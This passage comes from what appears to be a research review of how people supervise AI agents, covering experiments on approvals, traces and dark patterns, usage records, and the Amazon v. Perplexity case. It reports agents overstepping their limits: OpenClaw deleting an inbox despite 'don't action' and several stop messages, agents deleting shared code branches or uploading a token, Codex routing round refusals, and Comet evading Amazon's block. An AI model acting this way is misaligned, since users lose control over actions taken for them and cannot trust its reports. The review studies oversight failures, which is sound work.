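The standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than runtime approval and 14.5 points less than automatic review. The second difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People with standing rules answered fewer questions than the runtime-approval group but did not reliably save time over a single day.

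The 35 people with standing rules faced seven overreach actions each, which makes 35 × 7 = 245 chances to block one. Their "allow" rules let 15 through and their "never" rules blocked 31. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. The share that went ahead was therefore

(15 + 133) / 245 = 148 / 245 ≈ 60%

and in 133 of those 148 cases, the user had just approved the action.

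Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. It probably looked like the cautious middle option, but it left every decision for later. Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without affecting the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for that category, while 23 chose "ask". Wanting to decide later was reasonable, since they couldn't have known what the assistant would try to read, but they ran into trouble when they had to decide.

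### Why people approved so much

The standing-rules group had the highest approval rate for all seven overreach actions. If its members had approved 40% of the cases they saw, as the runtime-approval group did, about 80 of the 199 would have gone ahead, and the total would have been about 95 of 245 (39%), almost the same as under runtime approval. So nearly all of the difference came from how people answered the questions rather than from what their rules allowed automatically.

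Selection could explain part of this, because people who would have refused an action may have already banned it. But counting all 31 automatic blocks as refusals only lowers the approval rate to 133 of 230, or 58%. Setting rules may have made people feel that the dangerous cases were already covered, but Yan did not ask for their reasons. The groups may also have differed, because Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. Among the 94 participants who were randomly assigned at the start, the gap with runtime approval was 25.0 points, although only 16 of them had standing rules.

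In the automatic-review group, the model sent every case of overreach to the user, and people still approved 46% of them. A reviewer of this kind can do no better than send every case to the user, so a more accurate one would not have helped.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the runtime-approval group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Many travellers would welcome that call even though they hadn't requested it, and approving it gave the agent permission. Other approvals are harder to defend. Twelve of the same 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch. In the standing-rules group, participants also approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said, in a questionnaire before the task, the assistant should never take.

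These rates can go into the earlier act-ask-stop calculation, with the same gains and losses. If users approve 40% of unwanted actions, asking is best only when the agent is between about 81% and 98% sure that the user wants the action. If they approve 67%, the range narrows to about 87% to 97%. This calculation is too harsh because it treats all overreach as unwanted, but even half the measured rate would make asking much less useful than it looks.

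The participants themselves had little sense of any weakness. All three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable differences between them.

The experiment used written descriptions of tool actions instead of live screens. Someone supervising a computer-use agent might have to work out from a screenshot that a click would buy a lounge pass, which is harder than reading "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass".

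### Labelling what a tool does

A rule such as "never delete" works only if the software can identify which actions delete something. Yan built a program that does this for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call outside services. A language model reads each tool's name, description and input format, then labels what the tool can do. The program checks those labels against the user's rules before passing on a call.

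Three people labelled 120 tools, including many ambiguous and high-stakes ones, to provide the correct answers. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it. The model's full set of action labels matched the human set for 69% of the test tools, and its main action matched for 90%. In a simulation of "never" rules, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in a banned category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of banned tools it missed to 11% but caused unnecessary questions for 7% of tools.

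The model also labelled difficult tools inconsistently. When it labelled ten of them ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs, whereas ten clear tools always received the same labels. The program labels each tool rather than each call, so a tool that can both read and delete files gets the same labels whichever it is about to do. Yan does not consider the program reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. These errors did not affect the experiment with people, which used fixed labels that Yan had checked. Applying the same rules to clicks would be harder than applying them to tools.

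### Checking an agent's answer

Many users will leave an agent to work alone and check the result later. To help them, agents usually provide a trace, which records steps, explanations and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested traces in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

The experiments used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that Microsoft designed for supervision. Co-planning lets the user edit the plan before the agent starts. The user can take over the live browser at any point and hand it back, and the agent must ask for approval before an irreversible action. These features cover most of what a careful designer would want, but the user still has to notice that something is wrong before using them.

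In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, participants and the agent together made errors in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but there were only two.

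Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's steps as boxes and arrows. The citation display gave a written answer with links to supporting screenshots. The specification display listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests.

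| Display | All answers judged correctly | Wrong answers identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 57% | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 63% | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 77% | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. But an agent can follow sensible steps and still read the wrong number at the end. The flowchart emphasised the steps and hid such details, which may be why it did worst. The comparison between displays is only suggestive, because each was tested with a different set of three tasks.

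The third study was better controlled. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into Magentic-UI's trace, with links from each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this version and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace (35 of 48 judgments) and 77.1% with the new version (37 of 48).

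The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, and that the small gain of two correct judgments came from no longer rejecting right answers. When participants identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, though with so few people the true difference could be zero. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

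The green ticks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. To find such an error, a person or a separate verifier, as in TaskVM, has to look at the website again, because a neater summary of the same record can't reveal it.

Participants also changed their minds about what counted as correct. Some added items to an order after seeing the menu. One asked for all the tuna recipes, noticed that the agent had found five of six, and decided that this was good enough. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. These choices are reasonable, but they make a plan that the user approved at the start a poor standard for judging the result.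 They also make it easy for users to lower the standard to fit whatever the agent produced.

### Plans that sound right

Checking an agent's plan before it acts may prevent mistakes that are hard to find afterwards. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and setting alarms. The agent used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, and called simulated tools instead of operating a screen. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions one at a time, some could do both, and some neither.

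Three of the six plans contained a flaw. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, participants trusted about 87% of both the sound and the flawed plans, going by the group averages, so their trust didn't indicate whether a plan was sound. It looked well calibrated on the three low-risk tasks only because those plans were sound.

Letting people edit the plans did not improve this. Editing slightly improved the worst plan, but people also edited plans that needed no changes. For example, the agent's plan was already perfect for a request to set weekday alarms and move Thursday's. With automatic planning, the agent carried out this task correctly 95% of the time when nobody intervened and 89% when people could correct its actions. With edited plans, these rates fell to 75% and 82%.

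Correcting the agent's actions during a task helped most when there was a visible mistake. The agent often chose an itinerary for Japan that didn't match the request, and letting people intervene raised the success rate from about 5% to about 22%. The study by He and colleagues found no consistent benefit across all six tasks, and people who took part in both planning and execution reported a higher mental load. These results are some evidence for asking people about the steps where the agent is likely to fail, rather than making them approve everything.

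### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites use dark patterns, designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Unlike prompt injection, dark patterns contain no instructions aimed at an AI system. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern.

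They first tested six agents without supervision. Agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six of the 16 patterns. Even when an agent noticed something wrong, it didn't always act. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, noted that a data-sharing box was already ticked and decided it could leave the box alone. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

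Next, 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of its work. They could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip ahead to reject what the agent was doing. The table shows how often they avoided each pattern, with the five on which Operator had stopped to ask shown separately.

| Pattern | People alone | People supervising Operator |
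|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults, such as pre-ticked boxes | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

Averaged across all 16 patterns, avoidance rose from 72% to 85%. Much of this improvement probably came from Operator, which could avoid 11 of the patterns on its own. Nearly all the failures under supervision involved the other five, where the agent needed a person's judgment, and people avoided those only 54% of the time on average. People also avoided some patterns by abandoning the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which protects the user but leaves the task unfinished.

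Supervision also introduced new errors. People tended to look only at what the agent was looking at, an effect that Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. One participant said of the products on a shopping page, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then looked at the page again and decided they were too small. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 59% of cases when working alone and 66% when supervising.

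The interface made this worse. It put the agent's explanations beside its actions, and eight people described switching between the two and missing things. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took attention away from the page.

Forced registration, where a site makes an optional account look compulsory, was the clearest case in which supervisors did worse than people working alone. Many people accepted it because they were used to creating accounts. The percentages appear to represent success by four of ten people working alone and three of twelve supervisors, so the difference could easily be chance, and the low success rate in both groups is more informative.

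### Checks that couldn't find the mistake

People may believe they have checked an agent's work when their checks could never have revealed the mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who used a coding agent to write short Python programs. The study covers coding rather than computer use, but researchers can trace exactly which checks would expose a fault in a program.

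Each participant did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail in another two, and had a silent fault that those tests did not catch in the last two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they then rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

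One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the fault, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

The researchers traced where checking failed across the 71 cases. In six, participants relied only on the supplied tests. In 23, they made general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. Participants examined a risk related to the task in 40 cases and produced evidence of the fault in 35. Five people saw the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant, and four others recognised the fault but didn't fix it.

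An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent fault came immediately after a visible one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct program came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is weak evidence. If this pattern holds, people would be least likely to notice a bad train booking after a long run of successful ones.

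The user could also check the wrong thing when the agent buys the York ticket. Seeing a confirmation page establishes that the agent bought something, and reading its explanation establishes that it had a sensible plan, but neither shows that it bought the right ticket. To find that out, the user has to compare the date, destination and total with what they wanted, which takes less time than reading the trace.

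### Small samples and pretend money

The largest studies, by Yan and by He and colleagues, had some of the most artificial tasks. Participants supervised fictional purchases with money that wasn't theirs. People might be much stricter with their own bank accounts. Several participants in Tang and colleagues' study said they wouldn't want an agent to handle payments at all. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low stakes and so didn't deserve as much effort.

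Other features of the experiments probably made people more careful than usual. Participants knew researchers were watching. In the last two Magentic-UI studies, their only job was to decide whether an answer was correct, and at least half the answers were wrong. Someone at home with a reliable agent would find far fewer errors and have other things to do. Many participants also knew more about AI than most people do, which should have helped them.

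The agents in the 2025 studies are now old, and newer ones would make fewer of these mistakes. That lowers the total risk, but it doesn't make people better at supervising. Long periods without a mistake may even make people check less.

The exact rates are therefore unreliable estimates of everyday behaviour, especially those from groups of 12. The broader finding that people accept flawed work with high confidence is more reliable, because it appeared in studies with different agents, tasks and kinds of participant. A later section covers how people use agents in practice.

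### Asking about choices

A defender of human supervision could argue that these experiments mostly tested badly designed questions. People tend to say yes when asked "Allow this action?" and to skim a long trace. They might answer better if the agent asked at the right moment and gave them a real choice.

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied agents for blind and low-vision users. In a week-long field study, four people gave a browser agent 576 requests that it could in principle carry out. The agent reported finishing 484 of them but had finished only 189 correctly. In 182 of the failures, the request was ambiguous, for example because several drinks shared the lowest price. Interviews about a sample of tasks suggested that in 95% of these ambiguous cases, users never realised they had a choice.

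The researchers then built Morae, an agent that checks at every step whether the request leaves a choice open. If it does, Morae gathers the information the user needs to decide, then pauses and creates a short form that lists the options and how they differ.

Ten blind or low-vision people tried Morae alongside Operator and a simpler agent. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, compared with 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the simpler agent. They also made more choices that matched their preferences, averaging 4.0 with Morae, 3.0 with Operator and 1.9 with the simpler agent. All ten preferred Morae, although it took an average of 129 seconds, compared with 87 for Operator.

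Agents still have difficulty pausing at the right moment. In a separate test on 256 tasks, Morae paused at 69.8% of the points where it should have, compared with 59.1% for Operator. About two in five of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early. On tasks that needed a question, Morae succeeded 65.6% of the time and Operator 50.8%, but on tasks that didn't, Morae succeeded 44.8% of the time and Operator 55.5%. Morae's overall success rate was only about two percentage points higher.

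The participants couldn't see the alternatives on the page, so a sighted user might gain less from a list of options. But the bin-bag buyer and others in the study by Tang and colleagues could see the whole page and still missed the alternatives, so a list would probably have helped them too.

Showing people how their work turned out may also help. Halfway through their study, Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants the results of their first three programs, including any silent faults they had missed. The share of silent faults that people fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often and their confidence hardly changed, but their checks were better aimed. Practice could explain some of the rise. An agent could give similar feedback by reporting later that a booking had failed or that the user had returned an item.

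None of these results shows that a better question stops people from approving overreach. Peng and colleagues measured whether users got what they preferred, not whether they refused actions they should have refused. Yan suggests showing people which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them and giving them a short countdown to cancel a reversible action, but has tested neither.

For the York ticket, the agent would do better to list the two trains that fit the budget, with times, total prices and refund terms, and ask which one the user wants. This gives the user something to decide, and a wrong date would be easy to spot in such a short list. The card limit should stay in place in case the user picks the first train without reading the details.

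## Interviews, usage records and incident reports

Unlike the participants in those experiments, people who use agents in daily life have real files and deadlines, and usually nobody checks how they supervise the agents. Evidence about what they do comes from interviews, surveys, incident reports and companies' usage records. Most of it concerns programmers and coding agents, which edit files and run commands instead of operating a screen.

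### How developers say they supervise

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for work at least once a week. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers began supervising the agent before it started work. Some set controls, such as a list of things the agent was never allowed to delete. The developers then planned the work with the agent, agreeing on a design and splitting the job into small pieces that they could test separately. They reviewed the result after the agent had finished.

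The participants rarely watched the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the small tasks finished so quickly that a glance seemed enough. Stepping in halfway was also unreliable. One developer found that a redirected agent didn't get back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code. Others skimmed, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, however, code with silent faults passed the supplied tests.

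Developers sometimes matched their checking to the stakes, which is sensible. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would rely on. But developers also tended to trust the agent when they knew little about the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, because the lines "looked legit". Calibrated trust would require more caution in such cases, because the developer is less able to notice a mistake.

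### Why attention fades

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| What the 107 respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access than other kinds | 98.1% |
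| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Approve requests by default | 20.6% |

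The interviews help explain why people stop reading. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, but said the requests all looked similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third, with three hours left before a deadline, would let the agent generate, test and release the code without reading anything.

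One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user who won't let the ticket agent open the mailbox for a login code may want it to get the code another way, or may not want it to log in at all.

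Interviews and surveys reveal people's reasons, but the answers depend on memory and on how people like to see themselves. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, yet fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. In the full sample, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents.

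People outside software are likely to know less about what they are supervising. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports on people trying Operator and Manus, another general-purpose agent, for the first time. Many were unsure what the agents could do, how much detail to give them, and what they should do while the agent worked. They were forgiving even when tasks failed, which the researchers thought might be partly because the agents were novel. In *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026), a low-vision technology expert saw promise in Perplexity's Comet browser agent but had limited control over it. This is one person's experience, but people who find websites hard to use may gain the most from delegating.

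### What approval and interruption rates mean

Usage records show what people did, so they don't rely on people describing their own behaviour accurately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions.

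Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but approve fewer actions one by one and step in when something needs correcting.

That is plausible, but the records don't establish it. An interruption may mean that the user noticed a mistake, that the agent made more mistakes, or that the task was harder. Claude classified a large sample of interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users interrupted in 9% of turns, so if the same proportions hold for them, they stepped in to correct or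 inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who had a bad experience with the agent may have stopped using it long before that, so the rise in auto-approval could partly reflect who stayed.

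Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate could result from perfect supervision or from users approving requests without checking them. Suppose a user receives 1,000 requests and should refuse 70. A perfect supervisor refuses those 70 and approves the other 930, which is 93%. Someone who refuses 70 requests at random has the same approval rate but approves about 65 of the 70 bad ones.

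To tell these two supervisors apart, a researcher has to know which requests were bad. Yan had this information in the laboratory, but Anthropic's approval rate doesn't include it. The rate of full auto-approval has the same limitation. It doesn't separate reasonable uses, such as turning off prompts for an agent working on a disposable copy of a project, from reckless ones, such as turning them off for an agent connected to a company's live database.

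These figures may not hold for computer-use agents, because programmers can usually test code and restore an earlier version, while someone whose agent has bought the wrong train ticket can do neither. People may also need to watch computer-use agents for different things. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average.

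Much overreach happens in how an agent carries out a task. In incidents from Anthropic's internal log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches (separate versions of a project's code), and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Similarly, a user who only tells an agent to "buy the ticket" leaves it to choose whether to open their mailbox or join a loyalty scheme.

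Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, but these can add up over a long task. At that rate, a run of 318 actions, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, would include two or three irreversible ones. The real number would vary widely between tasks. Sending invoices, for example, involves many more irreversible actions than reading documents.

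### What people ask a browser agent to do

Perplexity's records of its Comet browser are closer to screen use. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) draws on hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with the browser and its assistant. Productivity and learning accounted for 57% of requests to the agent, according to a summary in *AI Agent Adoption Study*. EMARKETER's *Agentic AI's customer value emerges in everyday productivity tasks* puts the split by setting at about 55% personal, 30% professional and 16% educational.

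AI Agent Index's *Comet* reports that Perplexity advertises Comet for "wrangling inboxes", ordering groceries and staying on top of finances. The leading uses in the records included summarising course materials, shopping, research and editing documents, while social media and account management also ranked high. EMARKETER interprets the data as showing that agents mostly help with thinking tasks, away from the point of purchase. A shopping request may therefore mean comparing rucksacks without buying one, but the published categories don't show how often the agent completed a purchase.

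Comet's users were also not typical of the public. Euronews (2025) reports that most adopters were highly educated, lived in rich countries and worked in technology or other knowledge-heavy fields. Digital technology workers made up 28%. Over time, users moved from media and travel towards more intellectually demanding topics. Many people may therefore book trains as an early experiment, though the shift could also reflect what the agent did well in 2025.

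Five of the study's six authors worked for Perplexity, which also supplied the data. For the same reason, PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* questions how much weight to give a later paper by some of the same people. The concern is less serious for a count of topics than for a claim that the product works well, but outsiders still depend on what the company chooses to count and publish.

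Comet's records also reveal little about supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that Comet worked on its own once started, whereas ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive operations. Comet therefore has no approval rate to report. More generally, *How are AI agents used?* (2026) finds that usage research concentrates on American platforms and offers little evidence about which environments agents enter or how tightly anyone limits them there.

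### Stated caution and actual delegation

Programmers' accounts of how they supervise agents are fairly close to the usage records. About a fifth of Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they approve requests by default, and 40.2% say they let agents run with little monitoring. In Anthropic's records, 20% to just over 40% of sessions used full auto-approval. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the first figures are shares of people and the second are shares of sessions, but programmers don't seem to be hiding much about how loosely they supervise.

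The gap looks wider for private accounts. While 58.9% of the practitioners would never let an agent into their email or other personal information, managing accounts was among the more common uses of Comet. But these are different people using different tools. A coding agent can fix a programmer's bug without access to email, whereas someone who wants help with an overflowing inbox has to grant access. To find out whether people break their own rules, researchers would have to ask them about those rules first and then record what they do, as Yan did in the laboratory.

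Neither source shows what the general public would delegate to an agent. The practitioners know more about the risks than most people. Comet's early users had already chosen to try an agent, so the usage records leave out anyone who refused to use one.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works partly on making AI systems do what people intend. On 23 February 2026, she posted that she had watched OpenClaw "speedrun" deleting her inbox. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots in enough detail to reconstruct most of the events.

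Yue had tried OpenClaw on an unimportant inbox for weeks, and it had worked well. She then told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Instead, it began removing messages in bulk. In a comment on one of its commands, the agent described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep.

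OpenClaw accessed Gmail through terminal commands rather than by clicking through the interface. The screenshots show commands beginning "gog gmail", and the documentation for gogcli (2026) describes gog as a command-line client for Gmail, Calendar and other Google services. The incident was therefore a failure of a tool-calling agent, not the result of poor grounding or a misread screen.

Yue attributed the failure to the size of her real inbox, which triggered compaction. OpenClaw does this by replacing older parts of a conversation with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. Her weeks of success with a small inbox had been misleading because it had apparently never filled the model's context, so they hadn't tested whether the instruction would survive compaction. The same thing can happen to a computer-use agent, because its harness also has to shorten long histories.

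The agent later gave a different account. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But her question had just restated the instruction, so a model that no longer had the original in its context could have given the same answer. Yue's explanation fits how OpenClaw works better. According to its documentation, the full conversation stays on disk and compaction changes only what the model receives next.

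Yue noticed the problem as it happened, but she couldn't stop it from her phone. At 6.00 p.m. she asked what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down all its processes.

PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* quotes a reply on X claiming that the single word "stop" would have worked. OpenClaw's (2026) notes for the next update, a test version numbered 24 February, support this. They list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among new phrases that halt the agent, but each must still be the whole message. "Stop don't do anything" isn't on the list. A frightened user shouldn't have to guess the right wording, and a visible stop button would have avoided the problem. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being in a position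 to intervene when it matters. Yue was watching and tried to intervene within minutes, but she had no working way to stop the agent.

The agent told her it had saved a new rule to its memory requiring it to show the plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule should last longer than a chat message, so VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, by one of the software's maintainers, recommends keeping lasting rules in files, but it also warns that "prompts aren't enforcement".

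gogcli already let users authorise read-only access to an account. With that setting, OpenClaw could have searched the inbox and suggested what to delete, which was all Yue had asked for, but Gmail would have rejected any command to delete a message. She could have granted wider access after reading the suggestions.

Almost everything known about the case comes from Yue. PC Gamer raised the possibility that it never happened, because she hadn't tried the plain word "stop". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) lists it as an incident, but its summary is AI-generated and adds no independent confirmation. The new stop phrases are better evidence that it happened, since two of them match her messages word for word. The damage may have been less than "deleted" suggests, because the agent said it had moved hundreds of emails to the bin or the archive, and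 Gmail normally keeps binned messages for 30 days.

### What an incident proves

One incident is enough to show that something can happen. Yue's case shows that telling an agent to ask first is not a dependable safeguard, and that a user who is paying attention cannot always stop it. Incidents can also reveal faults that tests miss. A benchmark that never fills an agent's context won't show what the agent forgets when the context is full, and few benchmarks check whether an agent obeys a user who is trying to stop it from a phone.

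An incident doesn't show how often similar failures happen. Estimating that requires knowing how many people gave agents similar tasks and how many failures went unreported. Suppose people had given agents access to their inboxes a million times, and one failure became public. The agents might have failed once in every 1,000 uses, with one failure in 1,000 becoming news, or once in every ten uses, with one failure in 100,000 becoming news. Both cases would produce one public failure, although the agents in the second would fail a hundred times as often.

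Publicity also depends on who was involved. Yue's job made her story newsworthy, while an accountant who lost the same emails might have told only a few colleagues. The Daily Star also relays a Bloomberg report that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unwanted messages after Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave it access to his iMessage account. The two cases could reflect how many people were trying OpenClaw that winter just as easily as a danger in the product itself.

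Calculating a failure rate requires a count of attempts as well as failures. The field study that led to Morae recorded both for a browser agent, including many failures too minor to make the news. The researchers could therefore calculate how often the agent failed for the study's four participants, although four people are too few to represent users in general.

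## Court rulings and platform rules on acting for a user

A user can authorise an agent to buy the York ticket, but the ticket seller owns the website and may not want software shopping there. Delegation on a screen therefore involves a third party, the service the agent uses. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are fighting in a US court over whether the user's consent is enough.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

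Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the browser carries out. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) emphasised that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

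Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's agents in its shop. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. In its letter of 31 October, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser".

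Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept Perplexity's Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it during the appeal.

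### Two readings of "access"

Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, did so without authorisation, obtained information from a protected computer and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The appeal depended on whether Perplexity had "accessed" a computer.

Perplexity argued that access means entering a computer system, a definition the Supreme Court used in 2021. It said none of its computers had entered Amazon's, because Amazon sent its pages to the user's browser and screenshots went to Perplexity only afterwards. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has entered the retailer's computer system.

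Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant moves around the shop by itself on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Its lawyer argued to the appeals judges that the user couldn't be the only one accessing the site, because "everything stops" if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity (quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*). Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers (reported by Stockopedia).

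On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction against Perplexity. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the judges considered the Assistant a tool. They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with it, and that Perplexity had not done so merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were committing a crime by accessing Amazon, its users might be guilty of helping it. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser.

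Neither side's test is very satisfactory technically. Educated Guesswork points out that Perplexity could install a smaller model on the user's computer so that the agent works without Perplexity's servers. Amazon would presumably object just as much. But a company could also make the user's browser send requests that the user never asked for, so the origin of a request doesn't show who chose it. With an agent, the user usually chooses the goal and the model chooses most of the clicks. It is therefore hard to say who accessed the site, even when everyone agrees on how the software works.

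### The Power Ventures precedent

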